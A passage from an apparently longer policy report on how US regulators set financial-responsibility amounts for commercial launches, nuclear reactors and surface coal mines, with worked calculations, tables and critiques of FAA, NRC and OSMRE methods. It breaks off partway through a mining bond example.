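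The formula ranks reactors by hazard, but the regulation does not connect $185 per kilowatt to the cost of a radiation release or estimate how likely a larger loss would be. It also has no provision for inflation, and the first source of population figures it mentions is the 1950 census, although operators may use later data.

An operator with several of these reactors at one site needs only the highest amount required for any one of them. An operator with twelve of the 50-megawatt reactors would therefore need $13 million in total. This could matter for new designs that group many small reactors together, because one accident can affect several reactors, as it did at Fukushima.

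### Rocket launches

Under section 50914 of title 51 of the U.S. Code, a company licensed to launch rockets must show that it can pay the maximum probable loss. eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* defines this as the greatest loss that one can reasonably expect from the launch, and sets probability thresholds for which losses count. Losses to the public count if they have at least a one in ten million chance of happening. For government property, and for government staff involved in the launch, the threshold is one in 100,000. The government says the thresholds differ because its own people have accepted more risk.

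The FAA therefore starts with an accepted chance of a shortfall, not with a dollar figure. It finds the height of one in ten million on the exceedance curve and reads off the sum below it. If L is the public's loss from one launch, the required amount A is the largest sum for which

P(L ≥ A) ≥ 1/10,000,000.

The name "maximum probable loss" can mislead, because a worse accident is possible. The threshold indicates how unlikely the FAA believes such an accident to be.

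The company must have the full amount available for every launch, whereas a shipowner can use one sum for a whole fleet. The insurer cannot refuse to pay on the ground that the company broke the terms of its policy or failed to pay the premium.

### Ceilings and federal cover

A launch company never has to show more than $500 million for claims by the public or $100 million for government property, even if the model produces a higher figure. The requirement is also capped at the most liability insurance available on the world market "at a reasonable cost", so it can fall below the model's figure when insurance is scarce or expensive. The FAA decides what cost is reasonable, and the regulation's definitions do not explain the term.

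Space insurance policies exclude harm from nuclear material, so a company launching a spacecraft with a nuclear power source could not buy cover for that risk. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), a report that the FAA commissioned from a group drawn mostly from industry, proposed that the government pay such claims from the first dollar.

Above the required amount, the federal government covers a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars for licensed launches, if Congress approves the money. This federal layer rises with inflation, but the $500 million ceiling does not. The Government Accountability Office's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017) estimated the government's potential liability at $3.1 billion for 2017. The launch company or whoever else is legally liable bears any loss beyond both layers. SpaceNews reported that the defence bill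 of December 2024 moves the arrangement's expiry from September 2025 to September 2028.

Victims may therefore receive much more than the required amount. The argument over how to calculate that amount is mainly about how much of the risk should fall on the companies and their insurers and how much on taxpayers.

### How the FAA calculates the loss

The report to Congress by the FAA (2021) describes the method, and the committee's report reproduces a briefing with the steps. In outline, the FAA's analysts:

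1. list the ways in which the rocket could fail at each moment of the flight, and estimate the probability of each;
2. map the people and buildings that debris could reach;
3. use physical models to predict where each fragment would land and whom it would hurt, with separate estimates for people outdoors and people inside buildings;
4. run thousands of simulated accidents and record the casualties and property damage in each;
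5. add up the probabilities to find the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on;
6. find the number of casualties at the threshold probability, and multiply it by $3 million.

A casualty is a death or a serious injury, and $3 million applies to both. The analysts estimate property damage in a similar way and produce separate amounts for the flight and for preparations on the ground.

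The following hypothetical launch shows how much depends on the threshold and on the value of a casualty. It leaves out property damage.

| Chance per launch | Casualties, at least | At $3 million each | At $6 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | $30 million | $60 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 | $90 million | $180 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 | $300 million | $600 million |

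Under the current rules, this launch would need $90 million. Real amounts are often around $100 million, according to the committee. With a threshold ten times stricter and the higher casualty value, the calculation would give $600 million, and the ceiling would reduce that to $500 million.

The FAA told the committee that casualties, rather than property, determine about 80% of the amounts for flight and nearly all of those for ground preparations. Doubling the value of a casualty would therefore nearly double most required amounts.

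One advantage of this method over tonnage is that the required amount falls if the company makes the launch safer. Flying over the sea instead of a town, or launching from a more remote site, puts fewer people under the debris. But the calculation is much slower. The FAA can take up to 90 days after it has all the information it needs. The committee asked for full access to reports on the FAA's main simulation tool, and the FAA refused. Companies can see the required amount but cannot easily check it or find out in advance which change to a flight path would reduce it.

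### Where one in ten million came from

The government chose a threshold of one in ten million because it produced a required amount above zero, not because of a judgement about how much risk the public or the Treasury should accept. When it proposed the rule in 1996, it believed that the chance of a launch from a federal site hurting any member of the public was no more than about one in a million. With a threshold of one in a million, the maximum probable loss would have been zero and companies would have needed no insurance for the public, although Congress had clearly wanted them to have some.

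The committee wants to change the threshold to one in a million. Twenty-six of its 29 voting members, who included SpaceX, Blue Origin and several insurers and brokers, endorsed the report as written. The committee points out that about 1,000 American launches since 1986 have injured no member of the public, and that claims from failed launches have been a small fraction of the required amounts. The FAA originally worried that a threshold of one in a million would produce negligible amounts, but it told the committee that this would probably not happen for today's launches.

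The safety record is much weaker evidence than it seems. If something has not happened in 1,000 attempts, we can be 95% confident only that its chance is below about 3 in 1,000 per attempt. That limit is 3,000 times the threshold the committee wants and 30,000 times the present one. We would expect a thousand launches without an injury under either threshold, and even if launches were far more dangerous than either allows. It will be a very long time before there have been enough launches to show which threshold is right.

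Another difficulty is that the threshold applies to each launch, while the government's exposure depends on how many launches there are. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that the United States accounted for 217 commercial launches in 2025 and that the government expects 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries by 2035. Suppose each has exactly a one in ten million chance of causing a loss above its required amount. With 217 launches a year, such a loss would happen about once in 46,000 years. If the 10,000 is a yearly figure, it would happen about once in 1,000 years, or once in 100 under the committee's threshold. The loss would still be unlikely in any one year, but the government's risk would be about 46 times as high without any change in the rule, and ten times higher again under the committee's threshold.

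### The value of a casualty

The government adopted the $3 million figure in 1988, before the simulations. Juries then often awarded about $1 million for a death in a transport accident, and the government chose the higher number to be cautious. Adjusted for consumer prices, the figure would be more than $8 million today. In its 2017 report, GAO concluded that the figure was out of date and probably too low, and that the government might therefore be carrying more risk than Congress intended.

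The FAA had already hired the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, to study the question in 2015. The institute suggested roughly doubling the figure. It had little evidence to use, because no launch had injured a member of the public and it could not access a database of payouts for other accidents.

The committee argues for keeping $3 million. It says that the rest of the calculation is cautious enough to make up for a low value, that many casualties would be injured rather than killed, and that no other kind of accident is a close match. But the two figures it cites for comparison are higher. Settlements for small-aircraft accidents averaged $5.2 million per death, and the federal disaster agency used a value of $7.5 million per life in 2020. Neither is quite the right measure, because the settlement average excludes injuries and the agency's value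 reflects what society should spend to save a life, not what a court would award. Still, the $3 million figure dates from 1988 and is probably no longer right.

The committee's case for a low value also fits badly with its case for a looser threshold. If caution elsewhere in the calculation justifies the $3 million, then removing some of that caution is a reason to raise the value. For the hypothetical launch above, the committee's two proposals together would set the required amount at $30 million, compared with $180 million under the present threshold and the institute's value.

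### A new model with an old threshold

Before it had the simulations, the FAA used a much cruder method. Its analysts estimated the area over which falling debris would hurt unsheltered people, multiplied it by the population density, and applied a factor of 1.5 to allow for fires and collapsing buildings near the launch site. They valued each casualty at $3 million and added 50 percent to the total for property. The FAA concedes that the results did not necessarily match the real risks. It says it switched to simulations in April 2015, while GAO puts the switch in April 2016.

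GAO reported that the FAA's contractors had found the old casualty estimates probably too high and the property estimates too high in some cases and too low in others. The FAA fixed both, and both changes tended to reduce the required amounts. It did not correct the one known error that made the amounts too low, the value it used for a casualty. Because errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out, correcting only one of them can make the result worse even though the model is better.

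GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) criticised the FAA for not reconsidering the probability thresholds when it changed the model. The threshold and the model together determine how the companies and the government share the risk. If the FAA replaces a pessimistic model with a realistic one and keeps the same threshold, the required amounts fall and the government takes on more of the risk, without anyone having decided that it should. GAO also found that the FAA had not assessed how the new method would affect premiums or the government's potential costs, had consulted industry only to a limited extent, and had no guidance on which of its two simulation tools to use for which launch.

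The FAA agreed with the recommendations in the 2018 report but has been slow to act on them. It planned to revise the value of a casualty in 2018 but postponed the work for other priorities. By January 2021 it had concluded, with an industry advisory group, that the value should be $5 million. It then set up the committee, which recommended $3 million. In September 2025 it said it had finished its own research and would begin to rewrite the rules in early 2026. In May 2026 it told GAO that it now prefers the more detailed of its two tools for every launch, which resolved the recommendation about guidance. GAO still lists the other three recommendations from 2018 as open, along with the one from 2017 about the value of a casualty.

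In August 2026 the regulations still contained the original thresholds and ceilings. Other launch rules are changing faster. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*, from November 2026, includes proposals on when an operator must abort a flight and how to assess the danger from re-entering debris. The department plans a major overhaul of its launch rules in 2027.

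### What the threshold leaves to the model

A probability threshold makes the accepted risk explicit, so people can debate whether it is too strict or too lax. The FAA, for example, accepts a one in ten million chance that a launch will cause more damage than the company has proved it can pay for. People can't debate the $150 million for offshore wells or the $185 per kilowatt for reactors in the same way, because no one has said what risk those amounts imply.

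However, the stated risk is only the model's estimate, and the model has gaps. The simulations mainly cover falling debris. Analysts generally leave out toxic clouds and blast waves that do damage far away, on the grounds that other safety rules guard against them. They model buildings as generic types and assess unusual structures case by case. They ignore government property that is at the launch site only temporarily, such as satellites awaiting launch, although the government could apparently still claim for damage to it under the company's insurance.

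These may all be sensible simplifications. With a threshold as low as one in ten million, though, even a small chance of a serious omission matters more than everything in the model. Let e be the chance that the model misses some important kind of accident, and q the chance per launch that such an accident, if it is possible at all, causes losses above the required amount. The real chance of a shortfall is then roughly

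(1 − e) × 1/10,000,000 + e × q.

Suppose the analysts are 99% sure they have missed no possible accident, but if they have missed one, its losses would exceed the required amount once in 10,000 launches. The second term is then one in a million, and the real chance of a shortfall is eleven times the stated chance. More detailed simulations would not help unless they also revealed the missing accident.

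A threshold of one in 100, which one might use for truck crashes, would be much less sensitive to such mistakes, and insurers' records could confirm the resulting figure. No launch accident has yet injured a member of the public, so the figure at one in ten million comes entirely from the model. The FAA's analysts have well-understood physics for falling debris and a reasonable count of the people under a flight path, so they have more to work with than anyone modelling losses from AI would.

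## Amounts based on the insurance available: nuclear reactors

Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must require large American power reactors to have the most liability insurance that is, in the words of the U.S. Code, "available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms from private sources". The NRC therefore doesn't have to predict an accident to set the required amount.

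The rule applies to reactors that can produce at least 100 megawatts of electricity, which the Congressional Research Service says includes every commercial reactor now in the country. The statute lets the NRC set a lower amount only for smaller reactors, after considering the price of insurance and the plant's type, size and location. The NRC's formula for small reactors is based on this discretion. The required amount therefore depends on a plant's hazard only when the reactor is small, even though large reactors could do more harm.

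### From the insurers' offer to the regulation

A single pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), writes every nuclear liability policy in the United States. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report that the NRC had to send to Congress, is the main public account of the system. In *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, Hanson (2021), the NRC's chairman, approved the report and attached an edited draft. ANI supplied much of the draft's chapter on insurance, so the chapter is more useful for learning how the pool operates than for judging its performance.

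ANI is a pool of insurance companies, not an insurer itself. Each member agrees to pay a stated share of any loss, up to a maximum for each policy, and receives a matching share of the premiums. If one member fails to pay, the others do not have to make up the difference. The pool's capacity is the sum of what its members and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) are willing to risk. In 2019 the 23 members kept 66% of the risk on each policy. They passed 27.1% to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the nuclear industry's mutual insurer, and 6.9% to reinsurers around the world.

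In 2023 ANI told the NRC that it would raise its maximum coverage from $450 million to $500 million at the start of 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023). The NRC then changed its regulations to match. It needed no reason beyond the statute's requirement that reactor owners carry the maximum available, as the NRC's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* explains. The process doesn't require anyone to estimate what an accident would cost. After ANI's previous increase, in 2016, the NRC ordered reactor owners to match the new figure immediately.

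The amount was still $500 million in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements*. The NRC has amended this part of the regulations twice since late 2025 without changing the amounts. In December 2025 it added an expiry date to a clause about legal interpretations. In March 2026 it extended the rules to reactors licensed under part 53, a new route meant for advanced designs, so a large reactor of an entirely new type will need the same insurance as one from the 1970s.

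Each site's $500 million is a single limit for the life of the policy, so each payment reduces what is left for the next accident. ANI can restore the full amount and generally has, but it does not have to. The costs of investigating and defending claims also count against the limit, and they made up about $371 million of the roughly $522 million ANI paid between 1957 and 2018.

### The amount in constant dollars

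The NRC's report to Congress gives the required amounts up to 2017 in both nominal and 2019 dollars.

| Year | Required amount | In 2019 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $60 million | $518 million |
| 1975 | $125 million | $594 million |
| 1979 | $160 million | $563 million |
| 1989 | $200 million | $412 million |
| 2003 | $300 million | $417 million |
| 2010 | $375 million | $440 million |
| 2017 | $450 million | $469 million |
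| 2024 | $500 million | About $415 million |

The last conversion uses the NRC's inflation adjustment for another part of the scheme, where figures rose by 20.6% between 2018 and 2023.

The required amount has grown more than eightfold since 1960 in nominal terms, but in real terms it is about a fifth lower. Inflation has reduced it further between increases. By 2003, just before the requirement rose to $300 million, the existing $200 million was worth about $278 million in 2019 dollars, slightly more than half the real value of the 1960 requirement.

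Congress knew in 1957 that a reactor accident could cost far more than the $60 million in coverage that insurers were offering. It therefore had the government promise a further $500 million for each accident and capped liability at the total, $560 million.

For the next 25 years, the total available to victims stayed at $560 million even when insurers offered more. A 1965 amendment reduced the government's share by one dollar for each dollar of private insurance above $60 million, so seven increases in the primary layer only moved part of the burden from taxpayers to insurers. Inflation cut the value of the total from about $5 billion in 1957 to $1.48 billion in 1982, in 2019 dollars.

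### Buying what insurers will sell

The argument for tying the amount to the market is that no law can make a firm buy cover that nobody sells. According to Hanson's draft, no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million of cover, so the $60 million available for reactors in 1957 was already four times the record. If Congress had required much more, it would in effect have banned private nuclear power.

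The most that insurers will sell is a poor measure of what an industry can pay. The statute also accepts other proof that a firm can pay, including self-insurance and contractual promises from other companies, although reactor owners have always chosen insurance. Since 1975, the statute has also required reactor owners to promise to help pay for damage from one another's accidents, and those promises are now worth about thirty times the primary layer of insurance.

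The $450 million of insurance available reflected how much the insurers wanted to risk, rather than how much they could pay. ANI's members together had more than $300 billion of surplus, the capital that an insurer holds beyond what it expects to owe. Their 66% share of a $450 million policy was $297 million, or about a tenth of 1% of that surplus. The same capital has to support all their other business, and one disaster could lead to claims on several policies, but a total loss on one reactor site would hardly have threatened them.

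The insurers have reasons to limit their risk. A motor insurer can set prices using the crash records of millions of drivers, but ANI covers only a few dozen sites and has no record of catastrophic losses, so its underwriters rely on judgement. They might offer more coverage at a higher price. The law allows for this only through the words "reasonable cost", which it does not define, so it is unclear whether $5 million a year for a much larger policy, instead of the present $1.1 million or so, would be unreasonable. In practice, the only seller proposes the amount of coverage and the regulator adopts it.

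### Whether capacity grows with demand

A second argument for the rule is that a guaranteed market attracts more insurance over time. ANI has raised its maximum twelve times since 1957, several of them at bad moments for insurers. It raised the maximum from $140 million to $160 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It kept selling cover in the mid-1980s, when many American businesses could hardly buy liability insurance at any price. It raised the maximum by half after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and by a quarter after the 2008 financial crisis. Few other kinds of liability insurance have been as steady, and the fixed customer base probably helped.

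The table shows a steady supply of insurance but no growth after inflation. The rule may be part of the reason, because it requires reactor owners to buy exactly what insurers offer, so insurers never face customers who need more than they can get. The owners have little reason to ask for more, because the whole industry shares the losses above the primary layer.

Some of the supply also comes from the customers, through the industry's mutual. In 2019 the mutual carried 27.1% of each $450 million policy, or about $122 million, and outside insurers carried the other $328 million or so. The mutual had carried 45% of the risk until 2002, but it kept its commitment at about the same dollar amount when ANI raised the maximum from $200 million to $300 million in 2003. When the maximum rose again in 2017, ANI's members took on the entire increase themselves.

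Capacity can also shrink when a danger starts to look more serious. Several members left the pool after September 2001 because they feared an attack on a reactor. For terrorism, ANI replaced its separate limits for each site with one shared by the entire industry, and it restored the separate limits only after Congress agreed in 2002 to reinsure such losses. ANI says it would probably return to a shared limit if the federal programme ended. A rule that sets the required amount by the insurance available could therefore have lowered the protection against terrorism just as people became more worried about it.

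Under the act, the operator's policy covers anyone who may be liable for an accident, including the companies that designed, built or maintained the plant. This arrangement, which lawyers call channelling, makes the most of the limited supply of insurance. Without it, each supplier would want its own policy, and insurers would have to divide their capacity among those policies, since one accident could trigger them all. ANI argues that the arrangement requires the liability limit. That is plausible, but insurers can be expected to favour such a limit.

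### Whether insurers watch the plants

Another reason to prefer insurance, in Shavell's analysis, is that insurers that can observe care will charge careless firms more. ANI looks at each plant's operating record, including its radiation releases and its compliance with the rules, and adjusts the premium by comparing the plant with others. But the reactor's size and location usually affect the premium most, and an operator cannot easily change either.

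The sums are also small for a nuclear plant. In 2019 the average premium was $987,000 for a site with one reactor, $1.5 million for two and $1.9 million for three. A 20% penalty on the premium for a single-reactor site would cost the owner about $200,000 a year, which is unlikely to affect whether a utility replaces a pump or hires another safety engineer.

Refunds weaken the incentive further. ANI puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve fund for claims and returns part of the money ten years later. It had returned more than $782 million by 2018, or about 62% of the reserve premiums paid between 1957 and 2008. The refund depends on the whole industry's claims, so a large claim caused by one operator reduces refunds for all of them. This may encourage operators to monitor one another, but it does little to reward an individual plant for being careful.

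The remaining quarter has to cover ANI's engineering work, administration, taxes, brokers' commissions and profit. In 2017 it came to about $27 million in total across all the nuclear facilities and suppliers in the programme. That can pay for some useful inspection, but not nearly enough to replace the government's.

The inspection argument also does not justify requiring the maximum insurance available. The commission that advised Congress on trucking in 1979 wanted a minimum just large enough to make insurers inspect the trucks. The same reasoning would support a primary layer just large enough to make insurers inspect, and $100 million might do that as well as $500 million.

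### A measure of supply

Even if all of these arguments were sound, the rule would still base the required amount on how much insurance is for sale, not on how much damage a reactor could do. In the operators' own risk models, the worst accident considered at Nine Mile Point 1, in rural New York State, had an estimated economic cost outside the plant of $6.05 billion. The estimate for Fermi 2, near Detroit, was $56.8 billion, more than nine times as much, but the required amount is the same for both sites.

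Premiums vary with population and property values, so insurers evidently consider a reactor near a city more dangerous. The required amount does not reflect this difference. An insurer willing to take on only a fixed amount of risk may sensibly spend $1 million a year on the same hazard, but victims near Detroit would recover a far smaller fraction of their losses than victims in a less populated area.

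The rule's main merit is that it is easy to administer. Nobody has to defend a damage model, the required amount is insurable by definition, and it can rise without an act of Congress. The reactor requirement has lost about a fifth of its value since 1960, measured by consumer prices, while the trucking minimum has lost four-fifths since 1985, measured by medical prices. Tying the requirement to the insurance available has preserved its value better than fixing a dollar amount, although an ordinary inflation adjustment would have done better than either.

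### Retrospective premiums

In 1975 Congress added retrospective premiums, which raise more money from the industry without waiting for insurers to offer more coverage. Owners pay nothing in advance. If damages from an accident exceed the primary layer of insurance, owners split the excess equally among all large reactors, up to a maximum for each. The maximum was originally $5 million per reactor and is now about $158 million, of which owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any one year.

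The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 95 reactors in the scheme as of July 2025: 94 operating reactors and a closed one at San Onofre, California, that still took part. Together they could owe about $15 billion after an accident.

| | Accident costing $5 billion | Accident costing $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Primary layer | $500 million | $500 million |
| Owed per reactor | $47.4 million | $158 million, plus a 5% surcharge |
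| Time to collect it | Two yearly payments | About seven yearly payments |
| Left for Congress to deal with | Nothing | About $3.7 billion |

The yearly cap protects the owners but slows payments to victims. The owners of all 95 reactors would together pay about $2.3 billion a year, even if victims needed more in the first year. To cover the shortfall, the NRC can ask Congress for money or, if Congress approves, borrow from the Treasury. Later premiums would repay the advance with interest.

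The layer costs very little until an accident happens. In 2019, ANI charged $30,000 per reactor to administer it, or about $3 million for the whole industry, when the layer was worth around $13 billion. The charge is low because no insurer has taken on the risk. The security is the owners' promises to pay, and if some of them fail to pay after an accident, ANI will advance at most $30 million, about 0.2% of the total. The NRC reviews each year whether owners could pay, usually based on their cash flow.

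An owner whose reactor has an accident pays the same retrospective premium per reactor as every other owner, so a company with a single reactor pays about one ninety-fifth of the pooled cost. The premium therefore adds little to the owner's incentive to prevent an accident, which is already strong because the owner would also lose the reactor. It does give all owners a reason to care how well the others run their plants.

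### How Congress chose the premium

When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the original maximum premium of $5 million per reactor added up to $400 million. Together with $160 million of insurance, this covered the full $560 million liability limit, so the government no longer had to cover anything. From then on, the limit rose by $5 million with each new reactor.

In 1988 Congress raised the maximum premium to $63 million per reactor, bringing the total to more than $7 billion. According to Hanson's draft, the figure was a compromise between more compensation for victims and what utilities could afford. Congress noted that $63 million was less than a third of the total premiums an average utility would pay over a reactor's 40-year life, and about half of what it would pay in fees for nuclear waste disposal. Both comparisons relate the premium to utilities' budgets,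 not to the cost of an accident.

The 1988 law also required the maximum premium to be adjusted for inflation at least every five years. The primary layer has never had such an adjustment. In 2019 dollars, the maximum premium rose from about $24 million in 1975 to $136 million in 1988, and it was still about $131 million after the 2018 adjustment. The latest adjustment took effect on October 5, 2023, according to GAO's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023).

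The total can still fall, because it depends on the number of reactors. The United States had 110 operating reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020. Each closure eventually removes about $158 million, so three closures remove more than the $340 million by which the primary layer has grown since 1979. Closures do not reduce the cost of an accident at a remaining reactor.

New reactor designs will not necessarily replace the lost money. Reactors at one site that each produce 100 to 300 megawatts count as a single reactor for this purpose if their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors, which would owe at most $165.9 million, including the surcharge, after an accident at another plant. Six large reactors would owe up to $995.6 million.

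### What the utilities can afford

The NRC has repeatedly tried to measure how much reactor owners can afford, because the premium depends on it. Ronald Melicher, a professor at the University of Colorado, devised the test for this in 1976. He subtracted a hypothetical charge for a reactor accident from the accounts of four utilities and examined the effect on their finances. He found that they could pay $5 million without undue strain.

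The NRC's 2020 version used the 2018 accounts of eight companies and yearly charges from $5 million to $150 million per reactor. It looked at earnings per share, return on equity, cash flow and interest coverage, which it defined as

(net income + interest expense) ÷ interest expense.

A ratio below 2 counted as a sign of financial hardship. Exelon, for example, then had shares in reactors equivalent to 17.35 whole ones. Its net income was $2,084 million and its interest costs were $1,529 million, for a ratio of 2.36. A charge of $50 million per reactor would have cost it about $868 million, or $821 million after tax, reducing its net income to about $1,263 million and its ratio to 1.83. At $20 million per reactor, the ratio would have been 2.15.

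The study concluded that seven of the eight companies could afford a yearly maximum of between $20 million and $50 million per reactor. The present cap of $24.7 million is near the bottom of that range. The 1998 study found the same range in dollars of that time, which were worth about 50 percent more, so the industry's measured ability to pay does not seem to have grown since then.

The test is fairly crude. Two of the eight companies, the Tennessee Valley Authority and Pacific Gas and Electric, were below the threshold before paying anything, and Pacific Gas and Electric had just filed for bankruptcy. A subsidiary of a third company, FirstEnergy, had filed the year before. The NRC's analysts acknowledge that nobody has properly justified the threshold of 2, and that companies can change their earnings per share by buying back shares. The test also covers only one year, but a severe accident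 would require about seven yearly payments.

A more serious problem is that the accounts come from ordinary years. After the Fukushima accident, Japanese utilities had to replace the power from idled nuclear plants. If an American accident led the NRC to shut similar reactors, their owners would lose revenue just as the retrospective premiums came due. The statute lets the NRC defer, with interest, part of what an owner of several reactors owes in a year of undue hardship. That would help the owner, but the victims would have to wait or the government would have to advance the money.

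### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The primary layer has been enough for every American reactor accident so far. The largest test was Three Mile Island, where part of a reactor core melted but very little radiation escaped, and studies detected no health effects. ANI's predecessors had $140 million of cover and eventually paid about $71 million, of which $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses.

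The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54*, which supports the act, describes the payments. Insurers opened a local office within three days and paid about $1.2 million to 3,170 people for the cost of leaving the area and $92,000 to 636 people for lost wages. A 1981 settlement provided $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund. The insurers handled the claims quickly and well, but the accident used up half of the cover even though it released almost no radiation.

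Cleaning up the plant itself cost about $973 million and took 12 years. Liability insurance does not pay for that, so the NRC later required owners to carry separate property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site. An owner must buy more than twice as much insurance for stabilising and decontaminating its own site as for harm to the public.

Fukushima caused far more damage. The reported damage to the public was $90 billion or more, and a broader estimate, which includes decontamination, replacement power and lost reputation, exceeds $200 billion. Not all of the broader total would count as liability under American law. Japan set no upper limit on what the plant's owner, TEPCO, had to pay, but TEPCO could not have paid without help. The government set up an institution to support it, funded by contributions from other nuclear utilities and by government bonds worth 5 trillion yen,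 or about $60 billion.

The Congressional Research Service's limit of $47.8 billion for a similar American accident is based on each of the three damaged reactors triggering its own round of premiums. Owners could then owe three times the normal yearly cap, or about $74 million per reactor, well above the $50 million at which the affordability study found signs of trouble. The NRC may reduce the yearly charge when there is more than one accident in a year, and it would probably have to. The full $47.8 billion would then take many more years to collect.

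The American pool is still very large by international standards. In 2020 it stood at $13.4 billion, more than the combined private funds required by the next ten countries on the NRC's list. France, with 56 reactors, required the equivalent of $786 million, and China required $48 million. Most of these countries have no such pool, so the operator's own cover is the only private money available.

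### Modelled accident costs

For its report to Congress, the NRC collected estimates from operators' applications to renew their licences. The following table shows the accident with the highest off-site economic cost for one reactor at each of the five plants. The costs are in 2019 dollars, so the last column compares them with the $13.4 billion available in 2020.

| Reactor | Surroundings | Cost | Modelled chance per year | Share the 2020 pool could pay |
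|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Mile Point 1 | Rural | $6.05 billion | 1 in 324,000 | All |
| Sequoyah 1 | Rural | $11.96 billion | 1 in 155,000 | All |
| Waterford 3 | Urban | $29.7 billion | 1 in 532,000 | 45% |
| Indian Point 2 | Urban | $42.2 billion | 1 in 1.5 million | 32% |
| Fermi 2 | Urban | $56.8 billion | 1 in 139,000 | 24% |

The pool would cover the full cost of an accident at either of the two rural reactors, but less than half of the cost at the urban ones. The primary layer alone, at $450 million, would cover between 1% and 7% of these costs. The NRC concluded that the costs of the worst American accidents could exceed the pool but would probably not reach the scale of Fukushima. That comparison is uncertain, because the $200 billion figure for Fukushima covers three reactors and several kinds of cost that the models may leave out.

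If the modelled chances are right, insuring the whole loss should be cheap. For Fermi 2, a one in 139,000 chance each year of losing $56.8 billion gives an expected loss of about $409,000 a year. A site with one reactor was already paying more than twice that for $450 million of cover. The $409,000 leaves out smaller accidents, which are more likely, and an insurer would add a margin for its costs and for the risk of ruin. Even so, the expected loss is too small to explain why insurers don't sell more cover. They have no loss record to check a chance of one in 139,000 against, and a single loss of $56.8 billion would consume almost a fifth of the combined surplus of all ANI's members.

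## Amounts based on estimated cost: mining bonds

A surface coal mine leaves behind a pit, heaps of broken rock and bare soil. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires the operator to restore the land and to post a reclamation bond before it can get a permit. The regulator sets the amount of the bond by estimating what a contractor would charge to do the work. It does not need to predict an accident, because the land is certain to need restoring.

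The rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Determination of bond amount* bases the bond on what it would cost the regulator, rather than the operator, to restore the land. The operator can do the work fairly cheaply with machines and staff already there, while the regulator would have to hire a contractor, bring in equipment and supervise the work.

eCFR's *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* also requires liability insurance of at least $300,000 per accident for injuries and damage to other people's property. The bond amount is based on the estimated cost of restoration, which will certainly be needed, while the insurance minimum is a fixed sum for accidents, which may never happen.

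### From mine plan to bond

The Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE) regulates coal mining for the federal government. OSMRE's *Handbook for Calculation of Reclamation Bond Amounts* (2020) sets out the calculation in five steps. States that run their own programmes may use other methods if these produce large enough bonds.

The first step is to find the point in the mine plan at which restoration would cost the most, because the handbook assumes that the operator abandons the mine at that point. The cost rises as the pit grows and falls as the operator fills it in. In one example, a 115-acre mine in Kansas, the cost peaks about halfway through the plan, when one of the longest pits crosses prime farmland, four ridges of waste rock stand behind it, and the operator has not replanted any land. The bond for that mine is $1,419,064.

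Another example is a 20-acre site for an underground mine, where reclamation would cost the most once the operator has finished all the buildings, conveyors and roads. The bond is $1,238,468, or about $62,000 an acre, compared with $12,300 an acre in the Kansas example. A flat rate per acre would use size as a proxy, as rates based on a ship's tonnage do, and would be badly wrong for at least one of these mines.

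The second step is to estimate the direct costs, starting with demolition. The estimate covers removing every structure that has no approved later use. It does not subtract the value of scrap or abandoned machinery, because nobody can know what a failed operator will leave behind.

Earthmoving usually costs the most. Engineers compare the shape of the land at the worst moment with its planned final shape to find how much material has to move, then convert that volume into machine hours. At the underground mine, a bulldozer has to push 33,462 cubic yards of loose material. Its normal rate for a push of that length is 375 cubic yards an hour, but the handbook reduces this for the slope, the material, the driver's skill and lost time. Together these adjustments cut the rate to 39% of normal, or 146 cubic yards an hour, so the job takes 230 hours. The engineers multiply those hours by the hourly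 cost of the machine and its driver.

The next cost is replanting, with an allowance for plants that die. At the underground mine, local experience suggests that half of the first planting will fail. The estimate may also include the cost of sealing mine entrances or pumping out a flooded pit.

The third step adjusts the direct costs for inflation, either by adding an allowance for the whole permit term (normally five years) or by scheduling regular updates. The handbook's sample allowance is 10.79%, the rise in a construction cost index between July 2013 and July 2018.

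The fourth step adds percentages of the inflated direct cost for everything else the regulator would have to pay for.

| Item | What it pays for | Share of direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation | Moving machines to and from the site | 1% to 10% |
| Contingency | Unforeseen events and errors in the estimate | 3% to 5% |
| Engineering redesign | New surveys, plans and contract documents | 2.5% to 6% |
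| Project management | An outside firm to supervise the contractor | 3% to 6%, less for larger sites |
| Contractor's overhead | Offices, insurance and administration | 10% to 15%, less for larger sites |
| Contractor's profit | A normal return, or more for a risky site | 7% to 10% |

The averages that the handbook uses to derive its overhead and profit rates add up to 43%. The last step is to add the direct and indirect costs together:

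bond = direct cost × inflation factor × (1 + sum of the percentages)

### A small example

When reclaiming a hypothetical 40-acre surface mine would cost the most, a contractor would have to move 300,000 cubic yards of material at $1.50 a yard. Replanting would cost $1,000 an acre, and half of the land would need a second planting.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Demolition | $60,000 |
| Earthmoving | $450,000 |
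| Replanting, including the second attempt | $60,000 |
| Pumping out the pit and sealing wells | $30,000 |
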